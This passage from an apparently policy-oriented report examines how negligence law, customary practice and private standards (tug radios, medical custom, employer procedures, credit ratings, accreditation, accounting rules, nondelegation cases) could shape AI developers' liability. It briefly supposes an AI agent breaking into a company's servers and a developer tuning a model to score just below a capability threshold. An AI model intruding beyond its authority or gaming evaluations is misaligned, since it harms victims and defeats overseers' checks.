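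Hand technically held that the tugs were unseaworthy, a maritime law concept, but courts have applied his reasoning to negligence ever since. In 2013, for example, another federal appeals court repeated that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive as to negligence liability".

His general statement went further than the case required. Because practice was divided, he needed to say only that the owners who thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack". The case is therefore stronger authority for siding with the careful part of a divided industry than for condemning a practice the whole industry follows.

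### Deference to doctors

Courts long deferred more to doctors' customary practices than to those of tug owners. The leading English case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), concerned a patient who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he had followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted, even if other doctors disagreed with it. Critics objected that this let the profession set its own standard.

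Forty years later, the House of Lords' decision in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* limited the rule. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, suffered catastrophic brain damage in a London hospital when his breathing failed and his heart stopped. A doctor should have come to see him and did not. The family argued that a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. Timms Law's *Bolitho Test* explains that an expert for the hospital disagreed because he thought the risk of total respiratory failure was too small to justify such an invasive procedure.

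In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court could find a doctor negligent despite supporting professional opinion. According to isurv's summary of the case, the judge must be unable to regard that opinion as "reasonable or responsible". He expected such cases to be rare, and the family lost because the expert's weighing of the risks was not illogical. English judges may now examine the reasons behind a medical practice, but they don't simply replace the experts' conclusion with their own.

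American courts deferred even more, following medical custom "almost without exception", as Gibson (2008) wrote in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*. One federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of evidence about whether a treatment worked, because the issue was whether the doctor had departed from accepted practice.

Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, gave two reasons for treating doctors differently. Lay jurors cannot easily judge technical decisions, and courts assumed that medical customs reflected concern for patients, whereas profit often determines business customs such as the tug owners'. Even so, American courts let juries reject a medical custom if expert witnesses criticised it, or if the carelessness was obvious to anyone, as when a surgeon who customarily relied on nurses to count the sponges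 left one inside a patient.

### The glaucoma test

One American court went well beyond those exceptions. Barbara Helling first consulted two eye doctors in Washington State in 1959, and returned many times in the 1960s with problems they attributed to her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them tested her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, which irreversibly damages the optic nerve, often without early symptoms. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision. The doctor estimated she had had the disease for at least ten years.

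In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington ruled that doctors had been negligent as a matter of law, although experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. The disease affected about one in 25,000 people in that age group, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of people over 40. The jury had found for the doctors, but the court reversed that verdict, quoting Hand and describing the test as simple, harmless and "relatively inexpensive".

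The court gave no price for the test and did not compare its cost with its benefit. As a rough illustration, if a test cost $5 (an invented figure), finding one case among patients under 40 would take about 25,000 tests and $125,000. Among older patients, where the rate is 2 per cent, it would take 50 tests and $250. Testing the young could still be worthwhile under Hand's formula, since saving a young woman's sight may well be worth more than $125,000. But the disease can begin at any age, so doctors would have to repeat the test every few years, adding to the cost each time.

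Peizer argued that the court had also misunderstood the test. High pressure does not always mean glaucoma, normal pressure does not rule it out, and the instrument can scratch the cornea. Many other simple and fairly cheap tests, from urine analysis to electrocardiograms, fit the court's description, and doctors could not sensibly give all of them to every patient. He contrasted the one-in-25,000 risk with a Wisconsin decision that a drug reaction with up to a 1 per cent probability was too remote to make a doctor liable.

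Justice Utter, one of the Washington judges, agreed with the result but thought it "illogical" to call the doctors unreasonable when they had taken every precaution their profession commonly prescribed. He thought the court was really making the doctors pay because they could bear the loss better than the patient, and that this was close to strict liability, which doesn't require fault.

Gibson thought the figures made the profession's rule perfectly reasonable. But he also cited later research suggesting that the experts had been wrong about the custom, and that a high percentage of eye doctors were already testing younger patients. If so, practice was divided, as it had been among the tugs, and the court could have reached its result on narrower grounds. Gibson instead concluded that the decision had encouraged a wasteful practice.

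In 1975 the state legislature tried to nullify the ruling with a statute requiring an injured patient to prove that the doctor had failed to use the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". That wording refers to what other doctors can do rather than what they usually do, so a patient could still argue that a customary practice was negligent. In 1979 the same court again allowed a finding of negligence against a doctor who had followed custom but omitted a simple, risk-free test, according to LexPlug's *Gates v. Jensen Case Brief*.

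### The new restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" that summarise areas of law and sometimes propose changes. These private texts bind nobody until a court or legislature adopts them. The institute approved a restatement on medical malpractice on 21 May 2024, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025).

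Under the restatement, a doctor must show the care, skill and knowledge that comparable providers would consider competent in a similar situation, according to epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025). Customary practice informs this standard but does not determine it, as UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* puts it. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), Aaron, Robertson and King explain that juries may sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards, and that the restatement invites courts to use evidence-based medical guidelines. They expect states to adopt the restatement unevenly, and many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

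This moves malpractice law partway toward Hand's rule. A jury can ask whether a competent doctor would have followed the custom, which it could not do if custom were conclusive. But the definition still depends on what medical providers regard as competent, so a mistake the whole profession shares could count as competent care.

The restatement's treatment of guidelines is more contentious. *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) criticises a provision that would let a doctor use compliance with a guideline as a "safe harbor" from liability, but would not let an injured patient use a guideline in the same way against a doctor who ignored it. Both men took part in consultations on the restatement. Their objection would apply equally to an AI statute that let developers cite an industry code in their defence but stopped victims from citing it against them. Such a statute would give the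 industry a strong incentive to write a weak code.

### How caution becomes the standard

Relying on custom can also make the law too strict. Gibson calls the process "doctrinal feedback" and explains it with a doctor who is examining a swollen lymph node:

1. The doctor is nearly certain that the node is only infected. Reasonable care would be to prescribe antibiotics and see the patient again in a few weeks.
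2. She worries that a jury would blame her if the swelling turned out to be cancer, so she orders an ultrasound that she believes is unnecessary.
3. Enough other doctors do the same that the ultrasound becomes common practice.
4. Courts define reasonable care by common practice, so a doctor who omits the ultrasound now risks liability.
5. A cautious doctor who wants to stay well clear of liability has to do more than the new standard, and orders a biopsy as well.

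The process occurs only if courts defer to practice and practice keeps departing from the legal standard in the same direction. For the second condition, Gibson draws on work about vague rules by the legal scholars John Calfee and Richard Craswell. People do more than a vague rule requires if extra caution is cheap and they might face penalties even when they obey. They do less if taking less care is profitable and they will probably escape liability.

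Industry practice can therefore make the legal standard stricter or looser, as in the five-firm model. Gibson compares this to a speed limit that resets each day to the average speed of the previous day's traffic. The limit falls if drivers fear expensive tickets and keep a little below it, and rises if they seldom get tickets and are in a hurry.

### Is defensive medicine real?

The argument depends on defensive medicine, in which doctors give care they think unnecessary because they fear lawsuits. Gibson cites a survey of six specialties in which more than nine in ten doctors said they did this sometimes or often, and more than six in ten said they had ordered or performed unneeded invasive procedures. Doctors have also overestimated their chance of being sued by a factor of three, and the chance that a patient injured by negligence would sue by a factor of thirty.

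Other studies looked at what doctors did as well as what they reported. Emergency doctors who feared lawsuits the most were significantly more likely to admit low-risk patients to hospital. Obstetricians performed more caesarean deliveries where malpractice premiums and claims were higher.

The survey covered specialists at high risk of lawsuits during a volatile period for malpractice claims, so its figures probably don't apply to all doctors. A congressional research office warned that asking doctors directly about malpractice can considerably inflate their answers. Gibson replied that doctors might equally play down a habit that reflects badly on them. He conceded that the caesarean figures do not prove excess, because the threat of liability may have led obstetricians to provide care they should already have been providing.

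Doctors also had motives besides liability. Most earned a fee for each service, insurers paid for the tests, and manufacturers promoted new equipment. Gibson argues that the motive hardly matters once enough doctors have adopted a practice, because courts will follow the custom. That is a reasonable explanation of how the standard rises, but it weakens the claim that liability is mainly to blame.

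The evidence that some doctors practise defensively is fairly strong, but it is less informative about the other half of the loop, in which courts turn a defensive habit into a legal duty. Gibson illustrated the whole loop with electronic fetal monitoring, the tracking of a baby's heart rate during labour, which he presented as an ineffective procedure in a specialty that faces constant lawsuits. This single example cannot show how common the loop is.

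### Could AI developers claim the doctors' treatment?

A developer might argue that courts should defer to its industry as they have deferred to medicine. Peizer's first reason would support this argument, because a jury would find tests for dangerous capabilities at least as difficult as medical ones. Peizer's second reason would not support it, because release decisions are business decisions made under competition, and AI developers have no equivalent of a doctor's duty to put the patient first. A court can also deal with technical difficulty by hearing independent experts, without treating the companies' practice as conclusive.

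Developers' incentives give courts a further reason not to defer to their practice. A doctor who orders an extra scan may earn a fee, and the patient's insurer pays. But a developer that delays a release for an extra month of testing loses revenue, and if it skips the testing, an injured person may struggle to prove that this caused the harm. Calfee and Craswell would expect people in that position to do less than the law requires. If courts deferred to developers' practice, the legal standard would probably drift downwards. It need not do so under Hand's rule, which treats practice only as evidence.

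### What a court could do with a safety framework

Suppose someone uses the hypothetical Californian developer's model, which has a weak content filter, to make and release a pathogen, and the survivors sue for negligence.

The developer's framework and test results would help the survivors by showing that the company had foreseen this kind of attack, and perhaps that it knew of a better safeguard. If the company broke its own framework, a jury could consider that, but courts do not generally treat a company's internal rules as defining its legal duty. If they did, a company that promised more than reasonable care would be liable for breaking that promise even if it had taken reasonable care. If the company kept every promise, it could cite that in its favour, but the jury could still find the promises too weak.

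Other developers' conduct might matter more. METR and SaferAI compared companies' frameworks and found that practice on safeguards varies widely, so a court could often follow Hand's narrower reasoning and hold that the more careful developers were right. The survivors would need to show what those developers did as well as what they had promised, since in the tug case four crews had actually stopped at the breakwater.

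If every developer used the same weak filter, the survivors would need Hand's broader principle. They would have to persuade the court that a stronger filter was available, that it worked, and that its burden was modest compared with the danger. *Helling* shows how badly a court can weigh these factors if it accepts a simple account of a complicated test. A stronger filter might block many legitimate biologists, for instance, and the court would have to count that as part of the burden.

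An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help the developer a little by suggesting that the company managed its risks in an orderly way, but it would be almost no evidence that this filter was good enough.

### Is obeying a statute a complete defence?

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof, because a statute normally sets a minimum and a particular situation may call for more.

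In the tug case, the federal radio statute applied only to certain steamers carrying 50 or more people, and required equipment for sending messages, not for receiving forecasts. The tug owner had broken no statute, yet both courts held that it should have supplied working receivers. The Southern District of New York reasoned that the standard of seaworthiness changes with advancing knowledge and does not depend on legislation.

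SB 53 follows the usual rule, since it leaves other legal duties in place. A legislature can instead make compliance a defence, although the defences in state AI laws such as Texas's apply to breaches of those laws, not to negligence in general. Congress could also displace state negligence law for AI developers, which would remove this outside check unless Congress supplied another.

Violating a statute can affect a negligence case more than complying with one. In many states, a plaintiff can establish negligence, or at least a presumption of it, by proving that the defendant violated a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered. Since SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, survivors might argue that a developer that departed from its framework violated such a statute. The developer would answer that the legislature's stated purpose was transparency.

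### Harm and proof of cause

Courts consider these questions under negligence law only after someone has been harmed. The few relevant rulings on AI so far concern individual users rather than catastrophes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could proceed with negligence and product liability claims against a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge did not decide whether the company's safeguards were adequate. California's suit against OpenAI is not a negligence case, so the state can ask the court to order changes before a worse accident happens.

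A plaintiff in a negligence case must also prove what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. The evidence on this was unusually good in the tug case. The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast, and other masters who heard the forecasts had done so. In *Bolitho*, the claim failed on this point. The doctor should have come, but the family could not show that her visit would have led to the treatment that might have prevented the boy's injury.

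The survivors of the pathogen attack would have to show that the attacker needed the model's help and that a stronger filter would have stopped him. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. The developer could reply that he might have used a competitor's model or found the information elsewhere. It might also blame the attacker's crime, but a crime it had described in its own threat assessment would be hard to call unforeseeable.

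Smaller incidents are easier to litigate. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, investigators may be able to trace the intrusion to a particular model and a missing control, and the victim can add up its losses. Courts could use such cases to develop standards for containing and monitoring agents before a worse incident occurs. They would learn less about safeguards against pathogens, because there may be no small accidents to learn from.

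Damages also cannot fully deter developers from risking a catastrophe. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue could not pay for the harm from a pandemic, so it stands to lose far less than the harm it might cause. Court rulings also come after the harm has occurred. Tug owners learned from Hand's ruling that they had to supply radios, but only four years after the barges sank.

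## What happened in other fields where the law relied on private judgement?

Courts in negligence cases deal with one injury at a time. In several other fields, American judges and regulators have relied on private judgement in routine decisions for decades. They have used employers' own procedures, credit ratings, hospital accreditation and accounting standards, with quite different results.

### Employers' procedures as proof of fairness

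The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics, but does not specify how a fair employer should hire, promote or dismiss people. Employers responded with written anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures, formal evaluations and equal-opportunity offices. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how courts came to treat these measures.

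Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity holds that the meaning of a law can come from the organisations it regulates. When a statute is vague, managers and their lawyers devise procedures that resemble legal ones, and these spread until they look like what any responsible employer does. Employers' lawyers then cite them in court. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's admiring review of Edelman's 2016 book, describes how judges first mention a procedure in an occasional decision, later treat it as relevant, and eventually accept it as a defence. Other employers see that it worked in court and adopt it too. The deference is circular because employers look to the courts to learn which procedures will protect them, while judges look to employers to learn what compliance involves.

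In two 1998 decisions, the Supreme Court made grievance procedures part of an employer's defence against hostile work environment claims. On paper the defence is fairly demanding, because the employer must prove that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure. Dobbin argues that in practice a judge can now check that a procedure exists and ignore evidence of widespread harassment.

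In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 opinions that federal trial and appeal courts issued between 1965 and 1999. They took every fiftieth decision, in date order, from a legal database, replacing any that did not decide a discrimination claim on its merits. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of policy, office or procedure. The researchers counted a judge as deferring if the judge used a procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it did not.

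Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, describe a New York case in which a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. She pointed out that the company's policy required her to complain first to that supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged that the policy was deficient but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do". In a 1986 case against a Mississippi power company, by contrast, the court examined the company's rule against employing relatives. The company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, so the court ruled for the woman the company had refused to promote.

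Deference became more common. In trial courts it appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35 per cent by 1999. In appeal courts it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. Edelman and colleagues found deference most often where employees had little power, and where judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intentions. Part of the rise may reflect the spread of the procedures, since judges can defer to a grievance procedure only if the employer has one.

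Employees won at least part of their case in 43 per cent of the opinions. After controlling for the type of claim, the court and other factors, Krieger and colleagues found that each procedure a judge deferred to was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of the employee winning. The difference was almost as large as for a procedure the judge had examined and found adequate.

These figures do not show that deference caused the losses. A judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited the policy to justify the result, and some employees may never have challenged the procedure. Krieger and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from written opinions how a judge reasoned, but argue that conservative judges looking for an excuse cannot explain the pattern, because it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The pattern also held where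 an employer asked the court to end the case before trial, when judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. This makes it less likely that judges were using the policies as a deliberate excuse, but does not rule it out.

*Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) challenges the theory itself and argues for a more balanced model, in which regulators and business professionals construct the meaning of a rule together, sometimes agreeing and sometimes disputing each other's account. On this view, companies do not control the outcome if a regulator is willing to argue back. Employment law gives this criticism some support. In the 1970s, according to Dobbin, the federal government set standards for companies with federal contracts and enforced them, until the Reagan administration dismantled the system. Most enforcement now depends on lawsuits by individual employees.

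Some of the procedures also work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which specific targets that the company had to answer for increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, accepts that managers' versions of the law do not always harm equality. Courts went wrong when they gave effective and useless procedures the same weight. A court hearing a negligence claim against an AI developer could make the same mistake if it treated a safety framework as evidence of care without asking whether its tests and safeguards worked.

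### Credit ratings and regulatory licences

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In 1936 federal bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that private rating manuals classed as speculative. Later rules for insurers, brokers and money market funds also used ratings, so a private firm's opinion could determine which bonds an investor was allowed to hold, or how much capital it needed to hold against them. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, created a category of "nationally recognized" agencies whose ratings would count. At the end of 2000 only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had that status.

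Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets*, argued that these rules had changed what the agencies were selling. A high rating let an issuer sell bonds to buyers whom the rules would otherwise have kept away, and Partnoy called this permission a "regulatory license". Suppose a company borrows $100 million, and a top rating admits enough extra buyers to cut its interest rate by half a percentage point, saving it $500,000 a year. The company would have reason to pay for the rating even if investors already knew everything in the agency's report.

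A rating agency that sold only information would lose customers once its ratings proved unreliable. Regulators had counted on agencies to protect their reputations, but the regulators' own rules weakened that incentive, because investors needed the ratings whether or not they believed them.

The circularity was in how the SEC chose which rating agencies to recognise. Its staff mainly asked whether the market already accepted an agency's ratings as credible, but a new agency struggled to win that acceptance while its ratings did not count under the rules. Unlike employers, who took the content of their procedures from the law, the agencies did not take the content of their ratings from it.

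Before 2008 the rating agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities built from subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Those ratings were crucial for selling the securities, and the sales helped finance the rise in house prices. When prices stopped rising in mid-2006 and then fell, defaults increased sharply and the ratings proved much too optimistic. The losses contributed to a worldwide financial crisis.

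Partnoy's argument explains why investors kept using the ratings better than it explains why the ratings were so wrong. The same agencies, under the same rules, had a better record on ordinary company bonds. Mortgage securities were newer, and the agencies had little evidence of how they would perform in a national housing slump. The issuer also paid for the rating and could take its business to a competitor. More agencies competing for issuers' fees could therefore have made the ratings even more lenient, although defenders of the agencies had argued after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 that they normally did a good job and that the main fault was a lack of competition.

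In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and adopt other standards of creditworthiness. Replacements were hard to find. Under the current rule, each national bank must determine for itself that a borrower can meet its commitments. Examiners can challenge the bank's conclusion, but the bank now makes the first judgement instead of a rating agency. The rating agency had a conflict of interest, but the bank may also want riskier bonds for their higher returns. Critics of the reform complain that many statutes and rules still refer to ratings.

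Deleting a reference to private standards from an AI law, as Colorado did when it replaced its AI Act, carries the same risk. If the legislature does not supply another standard, the regulated company may end up setting its own.

### Hospital accreditation

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet federal conditions on matters such as nursing, infection control and patients' rights. A hospital can show that it meets them through an inspection by a state agency or through accreditation by a government-approved private body, the largest of which is the Joint Commission. The hospital chooses and pays its accreditor. Lawyers call this accreditation route "deeming", because the law deems an accredited hospital to meet the conditions.

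The original Medicare law of 1965 prevented the government from setting general health and safety requirements for hospitals above the Joint Commission's own. Associations of doctors and hospitals had founded the Commission, so the providers' own organisation in effect capped the federal standard. Congress removed that cap in 1972 and authorised government inspections to check on accreditation. In 2008 it ended the Commission's guaranteed status, so the Commission had to apply for federal approval like its competitors.

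Accreditors therefore now take their minimum standards from the law. To be approved, an accreditor must show that its standards are at least as strict as the federal conditions, though they may be stricter. The government and the accreditors rely on each other, but the deference is not circular, because the government writes the conditions and can raise them without the accreditors' consent.

Research on whether accreditation helps patients is mildly encouraging. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of studies from around the world, found 24 that examined patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported none, and no study found that accreditation was harmful overall. Some of the favourable studies found lower death rates in hospitals that met more of an accreditor's standards. This suggests that the standards measure something relevant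 to patients' survival, but a well-run hospital may both satisfy inspectors and save more patients without accreditation having caused either.

None of this establishes that private accreditors do better than public inspectors. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) addressed that question more directly by comparing accredited hospitals in the United States with others in 2004 and 2008. The accredited hospitals did better on most of the measures, but these recorded whether hospitals gave recommended treatments, not whether patients survived. Most of the researchers also worked for the Joint Commission.

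In a larger comparison, published in the medical journal BMJ in 2018, Lam and colleagues found no clear difference in deaths between Medicare patients at accredited hospitals and those at hospitals inspected by state agencies. Accredited hospitals readmitted a slightly smaller share of their medical patients, but not of their surgical patients. Hospitals were not randomly assigned to accreditation or state inspection, so other differences between them might have hidden a benefit of accreditation or created the appearance of one.

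The choice of accreditor seems to matter little too. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with hospitals accredited by a competitor, DNV, on 24 outcomes. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. With 24 comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference.

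The government also checks the accreditors' work. State inspectors visit a sample of accredited hospitals soon after the accreditor has left and assess them against the federal conditions. They have repeatedly found serious deficiencies that the accreditor did not report. A few of these may have arisen between the two visits, and inspectors can disagree about what is serious. But without the second visit, people outside the hospital might never have known about the deficiencies.

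Accreditors can miss problems without death rates differing, because state inspectors may also miss problems at the hospitals they survey, and many deficiencies, such as a badly kept fire door, seldom affect whether a patient survives the month. The evidence suggests that private accreditation is roughly as good as state inspection, but it doesn't establish that either is good enough.

### Accounting standards

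Companies that sell shares to the American public must prepare their accounts under "generally accepted" accounting principles. Taken literally, that phrase means whatever accountants accept, which makes it similar to the EU Code's definition of best practice. Since 1973, however, the SEC has made it more definite by treating the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, as authoritative unless the SEC directs otherwise.

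After Enron and other companies were found to have misled investors, Congress set conditions for this arrangement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Most of the trustees who oversee the standard-setter must have had no association with a registered accounting firm for at least two years. The standard-setter must have procedures for responding promptly to new accounting problems by majority vote, and must consider how business and international standards are changing. The SEC (2003) concluded in a policy statement that the FASB met these conditions. The FASB then had seven members, all working full time for its parent foundation.

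Its funding differs from that of the rating agencies and hospital accreditors. The act requires companies that issue securities to pay a share of an annual fee, which the SEC reviews and describes as an "independent, stable source of funding." A company that dislikes a new standard can't stop paying or take its money to a more lenient board.

The SEC can also write accounting standards itself. It expects the FASB to consult it about appointments and to deal promptly with issues it refers, but it does not dictate the outcome of particular projects as long as they protect investors. The SEC described its refusals to accept a standard as "rare", partly because it respects the board's independence. The best-known refusal came in 1978, when it declined to make all oil and gas producers use the accounting method the board had chosen.

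People often think this arrangement works better than relying on credit ratings, largely because of its design. The board's members do not profit from a lenient standard, and auditors check each company's accounts against a text that the company did not write. The standards also pass the three tests of independence that SB 53 mostly fails on the level of safety. A company can follow its own accounting policies and still break the rules, every company can break them at once, and the board or the SEC can change them without the companies' consent. It is hard to measure whether investors would be worse off if the SEC wrote the standards itself, so the case for the arrangement depends more on these features than on a comparison of results.

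One of the two main complaints about the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is that companies can still put pressure on it through politicians. In the early 1990s the FASB proposed that companies should count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. Companies lobbied hard against the plan, the Senate passed a resolution opposing it, and in 1995 the board required only disclosure. It did not require companies to record the expense until 2004, after accounting scandals had weakened the opposition. Public control can therefore make a private body less independent when officials side with the companies.

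The other complaint is that detailed standards encourage companies to follow the wording while defeating the purpose. Before Enron's collapse, accounting guidance often let a company leave a separate entity off its balance sheet if outsiders had supplied at least 3 per cent of the entity's capital. Enron used many such entities, some of which failed even this test. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC* reports that the SEC's staff responded by urging standards that clearly state their objective, with enough detail for consistent use and few exceptions. AI safety standards could face the same problem if a developer trained a model to score just below a published capability threshold.

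### Differences between the better and worse cases

*Let's Talk* (2019) lists three factors, drawn from Edelman, that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for companies. All three apply to SB 53's framework duty.

| Private judgement | Who pays for it | What outsiders can check | Who can correct it |
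|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' procedures | The employer | Hiring, pay and promotion | A judge, if an employee sues |
| Credit ratings | Usually the bond's issuer | Defaults, often years later | The SEC and other financial regulators |
| Hospital accreditation | The hospital | Deaths, readmissions and repeat inspections | The federal government, which approves accreditors and sets the conditions |
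| Accounting standards | Companies that issue securities, through a compulsory fee | Whether accounts follow the standards | The SEC, which can override the board |

Being able to measure results seems to help, but it was not enough for credit ratings. Anyone could eventually compare a rating with the borrower's record of repayment. But for mortgage securities, the decisive evidence arrived only when the housing market fell, after investors around the world had bought them. Evidence about safeguards against an AI catastrophe could arrive just as late.

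It is also a risk for reviewers to be paid by the party they review, but this doesn't determine the result. Hospitals pay their accreditors much as issuers pay rating agencies, yet accredited hospitals appear to do no worse than those that state agencies inspect. Repeat inspections may be part of the reason. Doctors and nurses also have duties to patients under their own ethics codes, even when the accreditor misses a problem, whereas rating agency analysts had no comparable duty to the investors who relied on them.

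The cases differ most clearly in how public officials supervised the private judgement they relied on. The SEC recognised both the rating agencies and the FASB. Before 2006 it had no formal system for supervising the rating agencies and relied mainly on their standing in the market. By contrast, it reviewed the FASB's budget, commented on appointments and could reject a standard it considered wrong. The government also gained firmer control over hospital accreditation once it could set higher conditions and carry out its own inspections. Four cases from such different fields cannot show that supervision explains the different outcomes, since accounting standards may be easier to supervise than predictions about mortgages.

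## How far may a legislature hand rule-making to private bodies?

Public supervision of private rule-makers is partly a constitutional requirement. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and state constitutions give it to state legislatures. Courts have concluded that legislatures may not pass this power to private parties, whom voters cannot remove and who may profit from the rules they write. Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine, and the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* traces it to a 1936 coal case.

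This objection applies more strongly to dynamic references than to static ones. A static reference adopts a fixed edition, which legislators can read before they vote, so the choice is theirs whoever wrote the text. A dynamic reference also adopts all future editions, which legislators can't read because nobody has written them yet.

Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law told doctors to measure an injured worker's impairment with "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA). In *Protz*, a divided state Supreme Court held that this gave away legislative power, according to WorkCompWriter's *Pennsylvania High Court Strikes Down Use of “Most Recent” AMA Guides* (2017). Justice Baer, in his *Dissenting Opinion* (2017), did not think the statute delegated any legislative authority to the AMA. The legislature responded in 2018 by naming the guide's sixth edition,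 which a doctor had used to assess Mary Ann Protz. That edition was now acceptable because legislators had chosen it, although they also made it easier for workers to keep full benefits.

### Coal producers and their competitors

*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a federal tax of 15 per cent on the price of coal. Producers who accepted an industry code got nine-tenths of it back, so a mine with sales of $1 million owed $15,000 if it accepted the code and $150,000 if it refused. Under the code, producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal could agree maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners. Every other producer that had accepted the code then had to follow those hours. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district.

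In Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, by agreement with miners' representatives, set maximum working hours for the other producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because a public official is presumably disinterested, while these producers were regulating their own competitors.

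The government argued that Congress had made the law and that the private agreement was merely an event that brought it into effect. Chief Justice Hughes answered that, by that reasoning, a legislature could call anyone's orders "events" and give them the force of law, which would remove every limit on delegation.

Congress tried again with a statute that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in 1940 because the companies were subordinate to the agency.

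In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same distinction to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, mainly in rural and poor areas. Telecommunications companies must pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund. Each quarter, a private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenue, and the Federal Communications Commission uses these estimates to calculate the percentage, which was 25.2 per cent for the first quarter of 2022.

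The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates, and the company may not make policy. The challengers objected that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. Justice Kagan replied that it is enough if a private recommendation cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rate of changes is hard to interpret, since the company and the FCC may have settled their differences informally beforehand.

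Federal appeals courts still disagree about how much control an agency needs over a private body. In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of regulating safety and doping in horse racing, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in December 2025, reasoning that the authority has the final say over neither rules nor enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). Six months later, the Fifth Circuit (2026) reached the opposite result on enforcement. It objected that the authority could conduct searches, levy fines and seek injunctions "all without the FTC's say-so", according to TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*. An AI law that let an industry body punish developers would face the same dispute. SB 53 avoids it by leaving civil penalties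 to California's Attorney General.

### California's test

California's courts are fairly permissive about delegation. In the California Supreme Court's *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), residents of Alhambra, a small city next to Los Angeles, wanted a vote on an ordinance setting a minimum salary for the city's firefighters. The minimum would be recalculated every year as the average of what the City and the County of Los Angeles paid theirs. Alhambra's city council refused to hold the vote, arguing that the ordinance would let outsiders set the city's salaries.

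The court ruled for the residents by five votes to two. It held that a legislature must settle the "truly fundamental issues" itself and provide safeguards against abuse. Alhambra would have settled the main issue by choosing parity with Los Angeles, and the safeguard was that Los Angeles had its own reason not to overpay its firefighters. Justice Burke dissented, pointing out that officials in Los Angeles had no responsibility to Alhambra's voters or taxpayers, and that a city of 64,500 people might not be able to afford the salaries of one with 2.7 million.

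In a footnote, the majority cited a Wisconsin case about a law that used private pharmaceutical handbooks to define certain drugs. The Wisconsin court upheld the law because the publishers produced the handbooks "independently of the statute and not in response to it". The California court thought Los Angeles salaries were set independently in the same way.

Courts scrutinize private codes more closely. The California Court of Appeal's *International Assn. of Plumbing etc. Officials v. California Building Stds. Com* (1997) arose after two associations that had jointly published a model code for heating and cooling systems fell out and each published its own version in 1994. The state's Building Standards Commission chose one. The other association argued that the statute named only the joint code, so the state had to keep using the 1991 edition.

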